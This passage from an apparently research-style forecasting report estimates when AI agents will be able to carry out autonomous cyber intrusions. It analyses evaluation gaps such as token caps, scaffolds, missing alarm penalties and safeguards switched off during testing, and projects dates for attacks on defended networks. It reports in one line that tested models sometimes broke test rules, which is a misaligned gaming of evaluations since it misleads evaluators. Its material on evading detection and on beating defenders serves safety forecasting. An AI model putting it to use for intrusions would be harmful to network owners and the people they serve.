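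The hacking forecasts mostly fit this pattern, but they don't show superforecasters doing worse than experts. Superforecasters expected elite exploits two years earlier than cybersecurity experts did in the GovAI survey, and the eight-hour horizon two years earlier than AI experts did in LEAP. If progress continues at anything like its recent pace, the superforecasters will prove closer on both questions.

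Some forecasts were too high, including the one for SWE-bench. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. A few expected more than 5%, partly because they thought AI would be disrupting the job market more by then. The forecasts of worm damage may also have been too high. Forecasters may underestimate what AI can do but overestimate how soon its effects will follow. However, the same AI Digest respondents badly underestimated at least one effect, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion at the end of 2025, when the outcome was $30.4 billion.

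The forecasts that were too low are also not fully independent, because they cover the same short period, in which progress sped up. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7, so a forecaster who relied on the earlier trend would have predicted dates that were too late on several questions. The errors are therefore closer to one big surprise than to a long record of bias, and next time progress could be slower than forecasters expect.

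For isolated tasks and undefended networks, most of the expert forecasts that have come due gave dates that were too late, so it is reasonable to move the remaining dates earlier. There is no comparable record for defended networks. The outcome there also depends on how quickly defenders adopt AI, which Potter and colleagues' experts expected to take longer than automating attacks (an average of 2.8 against 2.3 on the same six-point scale). They expected AI to favour attackers over the next two years, but their average forecast for year ten was almost exactly even between attackers and defenders. If experts have underestimated AI's progress in defence as much as in attack, their dates for beating a defended network could be too early.

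## Which gaps in measurement make the forecasts unreliable?

Every forecast of AI hacking relies on tests, which can overstate or understate what AI systems can do. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for measuring how well AI systems attack or defend networks, or how those abilities change over time. Each tester therefore chooses its own tasks, token budget, scaffold and human experts, and any of those choices can change the forecast date.

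If a test makes models look weaker than they are, a forecaster who relies on it will expect the threshold too late. If it makes them look stronger, the date will be too early. When the error is in a time horizon, its size in months is

shift = d × log₂ k

where d is the doubling time and k is the factor by which the measured horizon is wrong. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a horizon measured at half its true length makes the date 4.7 months late, and one measured at a tenth makes it about 16 months late. The formula assumes that whatever the test missed is improving as fast as everything else, which is reasonable for token budgets but doubtful for stealth.

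### Gaps that make models look weaker

AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons but up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models on its first two ranges, found no budget at which performance stopped improving. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens required no special skill from the operator and improved performance by up to 59%.

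Lyptus measured the same effect in hours. With five times as many tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That 3.4-fold increase equals about eight months of progress at AISI's doubling time. The Decoder reports that Lyptus took the result as a sign that it was still underestimating progress.

Some of that gain may have come from a second chance rather than from the extra tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed. The model could therefore pass tasks it had first failed through bad luck, without being retested on those it had passed through good luck. If a single attempt succeeds with probability P and attempts are independent, at least one of two succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)², which reaches 50% when P is about 29%. On a logistic curve with a = 1, tasks with a 29%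 success rate are 0.88 doublings longer than the original horizon, so a second attempt could have raised the horizon from 3.1 hours to 5.7 with no extra tokens.

Real attempts aren't independent, so a second one helps less than it would if they were. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. With that pattern, a second attempt would raise the success rate at the horizon from 50% to about 58%, and the horizon only to about 3.9 hours. The larger budget then accounts for a factor of between 1.8 and 2.7, or four to seven months. That is less than the headline result suggests, but still a large error for a forecast.

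AISI finds that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed token budget can also distort the doubling time. AISI's trend to February 2026 covers roughly 17 months, and the measured horizon doubled about 3.6 times in that period. If the budget had not affected the earliest model's measured horizon but had reduced the latest model's by the full factor of 3.4, the true horizon would have doubled about 5.4 times, or once every 3.2 months instead of every 4.7. The real distortion is probably smaller, but it would make progress look too slow, and this matters more for longer-range forecasts.

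Testing models with simple scaffolds, such as the one AISI uses, can understate their ability and so also make forecast dates too late. The best evidence of how large this effect can be comes from Booz Allen's index, where Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of 18 models with an overall score of 13, according to The Next Web. Once Booz Allen gave it a scaffold made for attacks, it rivalled the leader, Claude Mythos, which had scored 80 without one. On Cybench, however, the more elaborate ARTEMIS scaffold made almost no difference. Better scaffolds may therefore matter much more for attacks on whole networks than for isolated tasks. If so, simple scaffolds would distort time horizons less than results from cyber ranges.

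Both gaps make failures hard to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but that AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If so, AI could take over a hardened network earlier than the results suggest.

Testers can't estimate where a model starts to fail unless it does fail, so a test that is too easy puts a ceiling on the estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI's 2.5-million-token cap also makes its estimates too low, but AISI says that without the cap, success rates would be too high for it to calculate a horizon at all.

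A perfect score on six tasks is also weak evidence about other tasks of that length. A model that could solve only 80% of such tasks would still solve all of a random six about 26% of the time. Repeated attempts don't help much, because they measure how reliably the model solves those six tasks, not how well it would do on others. A perfect score usually understates a model's ability, but on a suite this small it could also overstate it.

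METR had the same problem with software tasks. It warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the uncertainty was already large below that. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR staff considered the estimate extremely noisy. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at AISI's rate for hacking.

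Small decisions in the analysis also matter more when models approach a test's ceiling. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in its curve fitting cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

METR's November 2026 update introduced longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Testers therefore need harder tasks or better experts to measure further progress. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, plus the time needed to write and check the tasks. AISI worked on Zero Energy for five months, about as long as the hacking horizon takes to double, so a range can be too easy by the time it is ready.

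Some tests are still hard enough to measure further progress. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in Elite, the top category of Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. But Irregular reports success rates, and nobody has published how long the challenges take humans, which is needed to convert those rates into a time horizon.

Another gap is that outsiders cannot test some models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra, which was still unreleased. AISI published its Zero Energy results for two Astra models on 1 December, almost four months later. METR's public page doesn't reliably fill such gaps, because METR has limited staff and may skip a model. The page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models with no time horizon.

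Evaluators with access to a company's internal information may still be unable to publish what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment was about AI speeding up research, but people forecasting AI hacking have the same problem because the strongest model at any moment probably has no published score.

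### Gaps that make models look stronger

AISI's ranges don't penalize an agent for setting off alarms, so an agent that makes a hundred failed attempts can score as well as one that makes only one. This doesn't distort forecasts for undefended or hardened networks. But a forecaster who uses the same results to predict when agents will succeed against a defended network will get a date that is too early, and no published test measures how large the error is for a network with skilled human defenders.

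The formula for converting errors into months doesn't work for stealth either, because it assumes that agents are improving at avoiding detection about as fast as at everything else. Irregular's scores for avoiding detection barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while success on whole scenarios more than doubled. If that pattern continued, the delay could be much longer than the trend in time horizons implies, unless agents became fast enough to make stealth unnecessary.

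Forecast dates can also be too early because agents are tested on small, tidy networks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. A simulated network has no half-finished changes or misleading records unless a designer puts them there. But a small network also offers fewer ways in, which makes it harder to break into, so the overall effect probably varies between organisations.

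The gap between performance on tidy tests and on real work could be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those that OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. At AISI's doubling time, horizons would take about two years to grow that much. But Naam used horizons inferred from scores on other benchmarks, not METR's own measurements, and the internal work was research, not hacking. The comparison is a reason to expect a substantial gap for intrusions too, but it isn't enough to estimate that gap at two years.

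Counting steps can also overstate a model's progress. In AISI's study of seven models, the best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%, which leaves more than half the work in the last ten steps.

A known completion path makes a task easier because the agent can be sure that a solution exists. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at Irregular's isolated tasks on finding and exploiting weaknesses, but it solved 38% of the challenges on FrontierCyber, where nobody had planted a weakness. Part of the difference must come from FrontierCyber's harder targets, some of which may have had no weakness that anyone could find in the time allowed. The two Astra models did solve Zero Energy, which also had no planted route. This measurement gap is therefore smaller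 for hardened networks than it was in the spring, when every completed range had a built-in route.

Training may widen the gap between how models perform on capture-the-flag tasks and how they perform in real red-team work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. No capture-the-flag task tests the similar judgements a red team makes, such as which business system matters most or whether a quiet week means that the defenders have noticed something.

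Time horizons are also usually reported at success rates lower than a long intrusion requires. METR reports them at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, which would take many more tasks to measure and would be more sensitive to a few broken ones. On a logistic curve with a = 1, the 99% horizon is 4.6 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours would have a 99% horizon of about one hour. A forecaster who assumes that this model can reliably complete 24-hour tasks will predict that ability almost two years too early.

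AISI's July 2026 review found that every model it tested for rule-breaking sometimes broke a test's rules, which could inflate scores if reviewers missed it.

AISI switched safeguards off for Zero Energy, so the result gives too early a date for when an ordinary attacker could achieve it. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI tightened the safeguards when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and limited a more permissive version to approved security users, whom it still monitors.

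How long that protection lasts depends mostly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Lyptus put the lag at 5.7 months on hacking tasks, and AISI later found a lag of about four months on isolated tasks. AISI's internal tests in 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. Testing with safeguards off therefore probably makes the forecast date for ordinary attackers about four to six months too early for isolated tasks, and earlier still for whole networks, where open-weight models are further behind. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

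### Gaps that could move the date either way

A time horizon can be no more accurate than the human completion times used to calculate it. AISI has only a few timed attempts for its six longest tasks. METR has better data, but Nguyen and Fithian note in their re-analysis of its horizons that it typically had about four human attempts per task and had to use an expert's estimate instead for 29% of tasks.

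The known errors in these times partly offset each other. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hired knew less about each task than a professional would know about their own work. The people who attempted its cybersecurity tasks were also less experienced than those who attempted its software tasks. Times that are too long make horizons too long and dates too early. But METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who spent hours on a task and gave up. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28 to 47%, which corresponds to two or three months.

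The error could be even larger if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow. At AISI's doubling time, ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction would shift a forecast by nearly six months. Nobody has done the same analysis for hacking tasks, where testers have timed fewer people.

Estimates of how long an attack would take an expert can change without anyone timing the attack. AISI's study of seven models put The Last Ones, one of the best-studied attacks in the field, at 14 hours of expert work, while AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview put it at about 20. That difference shifts a forecast by about two and a half months.

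Difficulty ratings have similar problems. On FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, so the labels had almost no relation to how difficult the challenges were for that model. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, but more of the Hard ones (39%) than the Medium ones (30%). If the time humans take on a task predicted AI success as poorly, the logistic curve used to calculate a time horizon would mean little. Human time predicts AI success much better on METR's software tasks, but this relationship remains largely untested for real, unplanted weaknesses.

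The choice of tasks affects a model's measured horizon even when the human times are right. When METR (2026) enlarged its software suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models themselves had not changed. Because the older models moved down and the newer ones up, the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The number of tasks can also make the estimates look more certain than they are, because METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related problems, and a model that solves one task in a family is more likely to solve the others.

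AISI's trend also relies on few models, but reassuringly, no single model changes it much. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, a tenfold rise in the horizon would take about 14 to 17 months.

The range is narrow because the models lie fairly close to a single line, so removing any one of them doesn't change the slope much. But the remaining models were all tested on the same tasks, with the same human times, scaffold and token cap, so an error in any of these affects every version of the calculation.

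Errors that grow with task length would change the doubling time itself, and leaving out one model would not reveal them. If AISI's times were right for short tasks but twice the true figure for tasks near the latest model's horizon, the horizon would have doubled 2.6 times in 17 months instead of 3.6, for a doubling time of 6.5 months. If the long times were half the true figure, the doubling time would be 3.7 months. Both results are outside AISI's range, and AISI has the fewest timed experts for the longest tasks.

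AISI's check also covers only models released before Mythos Preview, so it can't settle whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 started a faster trend.

The newest evidence is even narrower, since it comes from one institute, AISI, which tested three OpenAI models on the Zero Energy network. AISI plans to test other companies' models there, but for now nobody knows whether an Anthropic or Google model could have solved it earlier, which would make the implied date too late. The network may also have happened to suit OpenAI's models. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked in the opposite order on Booz Allen's network and Irregular's scenarios, so a ranking from one test range may not hold on another.

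A model's name can also cover several versions, like the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April and May. METR labels the version it measured as "early". If a forecaster plots the newer version's better result at the date of the first version, progress looks about a month faster than it was. If the forecaster keeps only the first result, the model looks weaker than it is.

### Direction and size

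These gaps affect different steps of the ladder, so they don't cancel out. Token caps and test ceilings mainly hide what models can do on isolated tasks, while the lack of alarms affects forecasts for defended networks. For the lower steps, the errors so far have mostly made forecast dates too late. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no evidence that progress was slowing. Where a conversion makes sense, the table converts errors into months using AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

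| Gap | Effect on the forecast date | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Token budgets | Too late | 4 to 7 months for one model, or 8 if a second attempt made no difference |
| Simple scaffolds | Too late | One model rose from 13 to rival a leader on 80; almost no effect on Cybench |
| Test ceilings | Usually too late | METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 spans about 17 months |
| Unreleased models | Too late | Almost 4 months for Astra |
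| No penalty for alarms | Too early for defended networks | Unknown |
| Small, tidy networks | Usually too early | Unknown for hacking; a factor of 33 to 41 in one comparison of research work |
| Known completion paths | Too early | GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of set tasks but 38% of challenges on real products |
| Success rates below 99% | Too early for long operations | Almost 2 years between the 50% and 99% horizons, if a = 1 |
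| Broken test rules | Too early | No known effect on AISI's published scores |
| Safeguards switched off | Too early for ordinary attackers | About 4 to 6 months on isolated tasks, more on networks |
| Few timed experts | Either | Nearly 6 months each way on software tasks |
| Estimated human times | Either | About 2.5 months for The Last Ones |
| Choice of tasks | Either | GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, worth 3 months |
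| Few models per trend | Either | About 3 months over a tenfold rise in the horizon |
| One institute and one developer | Either | Unknown |
| Several versions under one name | Either | About 1 month for Mythos Preview |

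## What dates do the public figures imply?

Published figures imply that an AI agent will reach an even chance of completing a 40-hour hacking task between September 2026 and November 2027. The date depends on which figures a forecaster uses for how capable models were in February 2026 and how fast they improve.

### The projection formula

If a time horizon grows exponentially, the time until it reaches a target length is

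months = d × log₂(L / H)

where d is the doubling time, L is the length of the target task and H is the present horizon. The answer holds for the same success rate as H, here 50%.

Lyptus's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives two starting points for February 2026: 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on a small token budget and 10.5 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex on a larger one. A forecaster can use Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months or the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found. The 3.6-month figure comes mostly from software tasks, so using it here assumes that AI improves at hacking as fast as it does at programming.

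A 40-hour task is 12.5 times as long as a 3.2-hour horizon. Reaching it takes 3.64 doublings, or 21 months at 5.7 months per doubling. Starting from a 10.5-hour horizon, it takes 1.93 doublings, or seven months at the faster rate. The table also covers a 20-hour task and a 160-hour task, which is about a month's work for one specialist.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling time | 20 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours |
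|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 hours | 5.7 months | May 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 3.2 hours | 3.6 months | December 2026 | March 2027 | October 2027 |
| 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | July 2026 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 10.5 hours | 3.6 months | May 2026 | September 2026 | April 2027 |

Higher reliability takes longer to reach. If success falls with task length as in the earlier worked example (a = 1), an 80% chance of success requires 1.39 more doublings than a 50% chance. The dates for 160-hour tasks then range from September 2027 to June 2029.

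The bottom row may be too optimistic, because a similar projection for software would have overshot. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. If the best horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 68 hours by November, but the figure on METR's new, harder tasks was up to 27 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, starting from a five-hour horizon. In March she called her software forecasts much too conservative, but the November figure was close to her original forecast. Both comparisons are rough because METR changed its tasks.

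### Testing the method on a 20-hour attack

In May 2026 the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack in six of ten attempts. Lyptus's lower horizon of 3.2 hours and its own doubling time would have put that success in May 2027, a year too late. Changing the starting horizon moves this projection more than changing the doubling time does. Starting from 10.5 hours brings it forward ten months, to July 2026, while using the faster doubling time with the 3.2-hour horizon brings it forward by between five and six months.

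Whether the starting point or the doubling time affects the date more depends on the length of the task. A wrong starting point shifts every date by the same amount, while the effect of a wrong doubling time grows with each doubling still needed. With these figures, the two effects are equal for a task of about 80 hours. For a 160-hour task, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 12 months and the choice of starting point moves it by ten.

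ErnestScribbler found a 10% error in the doubling time and a 2.3-fold error in the horizon in METR's data. If errors of this size are also typical for hacking, the first would move the slowest 40-hour projection by two months and the second would move it by seven.

The 20-hour case is still only a rough test. AISI allowed far more tokens than Lyptus did, and its range is one connected attack, while Lyptus used isolated tasks. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%. Epoch AI also put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in its index. If a model on that trend had passed seven months later, in December 2026, the result would have fallen halfway between the two projections. The case shows how sensitive the method is to its starting point, but it doesn't prove that 10.5 hours is the right one.

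AISI's isolated tasks allow a cleaner comparison because the tasks and the token limit stay the same throughout. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, at 16 minutes. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would reach eight hours around August 2027. But by May 2026, 15 months earlier, Mythos Preview was already solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The starting point again explains part of the gap, since AISI describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in hacking.

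An older projection missed by even more, again because of its starting point. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) gives a six-minute horizon and a five-month doubling time for mid-2025. Those figures would have put a 3.2-hour horizon in July 2027, 17 months too late.

### Why long attacks can suddenly start to succeed

The projection formula describes smooth growth, but completed intrusions can increase in jumps. For a 32-step attack with independent steps, the pⁿ calculation gives:

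| Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72.5% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 95% to 98% barely changes the score on a test of single steps but nearly triples the number of completed attacks. More generally, a small percentage improvement at each step raises overall success by about 32 times that percentage. Irregular saw a related weakness in GPT-5.2-Codex, which showed knowledge of the individual techniques but was unreliable at ordering and adapting them over a long attack.

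Real steps aren't independent, and retries make the biggest difference. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tries would complete 32 steps less than 0.1% of the time if it had only one try per step. If it gets a second try that is independent of the first, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and its overall rate to 27%. A third independent try raises the overall rate to 77%. An agent can therefore go from almost always failing to usually succeeding without getting better at any single try, provided that it notices its mistakes and has enough tokens to try again.

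An agent may also find another route around a step it cannot do. But retrying does not help with a step that the model fails every time. GLM-5.2 may have met such a step on AISI's 32-step range, where, according to AISI, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. If a single step is the obstacle, a successor that can do it may go from completing no attacks to completing many.

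Defenders make retries much less useful. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and s the chance that a failed try gets the agent stopped. With unlimited retries, the chance of getting past a step is

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − s))

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tries would fail about eight times over a full 32-step attack. Its chance of finishing depends on how often a failure gets it stopped.

| Chance that a failed try gets the agent stopped | Success over 32 steps |
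|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 2% |

The same agent could look perfect on an unwatched range and nearly useless against alert defenders.

### Dates for the five steps

The last column gives this report's estimates. Each range has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing the date, a probability based on judgement rather than calculated with a model.

| Step | Reached by December 2026? | Earliest public evidence | This report's estimate |
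|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert-level isolated tasks | Yes | 2025 for a single success, April 2026 for most attempts | – |
| 2. Undefended network | Yes, starting inside | April 2026 for three successes in ten, May for six | – |
| 3. Hardened network | Yes, for a small network, starting inside | December 2026 | – |
| 4. Defended network | Once, against slow defenders | July 2026 | Mid-2027 to early 2029 for competent defenders |
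| 5. Professional operations | No | None | 2028 to 2030 |

The "yes" for the third step is the least certain. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC's warning that the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. Zero Energy also doesn't add a data point to the time-horizon projections, because AISI can't quantify how much harder it is than the 20-hour range. The next version should help separate breaking in from moving around inside, because AISI will test models both from outside the network and from an existing foothold, according to Thesis9.

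The fourth step depends on how long defenders take to stop the attack. Under the earlier formula for a race between attacker and defender, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack, which takes 15.4 hours, has even odds if defenders take 22 hours on average.

Many real defenders are slower. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites investigations by the security company Mandiant in which attackers in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before being detected. At that rate, an agent would have about a 97% chance of finishing a 15.4-hour attack unnoticed. Even an agent ten times as easy to notice would have a 73% chance. These figures overstate the attacker's chances, because staff are less likely to need outside investigators for an intrusion they stop within minutes. Still, AI can probably already break into some defended networks. The NCSC considers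 it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, though it expects such attacks to be detectable.

The estimate for competent defenders assumes that they stop an intruder in about two hours on average. Professional red teams don't always beat faster defenders, as CISA's team found at the water utility, so requiring an agent to beat a 20-minute response would be too strict. To have even odds against a two-hour response, an agent would need to finish in 83 minutes, about 11 times as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's median. Nobody has published enough attack times to establish a trend, so the calculation assumes that they halve as often as the time horizon doubles. Agents would then reach the required speed in December 2027 if attack times halve every 3.6 months, or in July 2028 if they halve every 5.7 months.

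The range adds about six months at each end. AI could reach this level earlier because agents can work in parallel, or because they may become harder to detect. It could reach it later because defenders will automate too, and because some parts of an attack, such as waiting for an employee to open a message, don't get faster with a better model. In November 2026, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years. That fits the same period, but attacks with human operators would also fulfil the warning.

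For the fifth step, suppose that a professional operation takes five people three months, or about 2,400 hours. The projection formula then gives June 2028 with the higher start and faster doubling, and August 2030 with the lower start and slower doubling. The range of 2028 to 2030 covers both dates and leaves a few months before June 2028 in case progress is faster. The range uses 50% reliability because professionals fail too, and nobody has published their success rate against comparable defenders.

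This is the weakest estimate. It extends a trend in isolated tasks to lengths hundreds of times beyond the measured horizons, and it assumes that models learn to keep their access as fast as they learn to gain it. Even among the human intruders in Mandiant's data, only a quarter would remain undetected after four weeks if their daily chance of detection stayed constant. An agent must also reach the fourth step before the fifth, so a long delay against competent defenders would push back both.

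### What could move the dates

The cost of computing looks unlikely to delay a single agent for long. Four weeks of continuous work would cost about $7,300 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median rate on Zero Energy of about $11 an hour, compared with $9,600 for a specialist working 160 hours at $60 an hour. Cost could be more of an obstacle for large groups. Running 700 agents for two days, as many as attacked Hugging Face, would cost about $370,000 at the same hourly rate.

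Restricted access may delay attackers without delaying the capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that limits on particular models delay particular attacks but achieve less delay overall, since another developer soon matches the model and a good scaffold can make up for a weaker one. But the system it tested scored nine out of nine with expert assistance and zero out of nine autonomously, so a restriction could still hold back attackers without that expertise. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would do more, because it would delay the models themselves.

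Better defence would change what an AI has to overcome. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. Faster fixes remove some of the attacker's routes, although each organisation still has to install them. Defenders may also be slow to automate their response. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

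AI performance on real work could also improve more slowly than test scores. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's models could handle in the company's own research grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If the same is true of intrusions, the doubling times in the projections are too short, and dates near the later ends of the ranges are more likely.

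Progress may instead speed up because AI helps to build its successors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Recent doubling times already reflect some of this acceleration, so simply halving them would count that part twice. If the pace doubled again from December 2026, the slowest projection for a 160-hour task would move from October 2028 to November 2027.

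### When openly downloadable models catch up

The dates so far concern the strongest models, most of which run only on their developers' computers. Open-weight models follow some months later.

| Estimate of the lag | Evidence | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | Isolated tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Isolated tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step simulated attack | Just under 7 |
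| NCSC, December 2026 | AISI's reporting | 4 to 6 |

Adding Lyptus's estimated lag of 5.7 months to the dates of the closed models' results implies that open-weight models could break into an undefended network by about November 2026 and a small hardened one by about May 2027. The first date may be too early, because no published test yet shows an open-weight model completing AISI's 32-step attack. A lag of 4 to 10 months, which covers all the estimates, gives a date by March 2027 for the undefended network and between March and September 2027 for the hardened one, in line with the NCSC's forecast.

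Applying the same lag to the two remaining steps gives late 2027 to late 2029 against competent defenders, and mid-2028 to late 2031 for professional operations. These are also this report's estimates, and they assume that companies keep releasing their strongest models openly. The lag may also differ between skills. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on a test of developing exploits, up from 24% for the previous best open model, but that the best closed models were still well ahead.

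Open models also cost less to run. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at its 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, so a completed attack could cost much more, if it can complete one at all.

The delay before attacks can be shorter or longer than the lag between release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates that lag from the time a sophisticated attacker needs to find an adequate substitute by any means, and from the time until someone uses the substitute. Someone who stole a closed model wouldn't have to wait for an open one, while a less skilled group might need months to put a new open model to work.

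Attackers can also benefit from AI before it is fully autonomous. In mid-2026 the law and security publication Lawfare judged that open-weight models couldn't yet run completely automated campaigns on request but were already speeding up expert users. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, none of which used new weaknesses. The NCSC linked the rise partly to cheap, capable open models.
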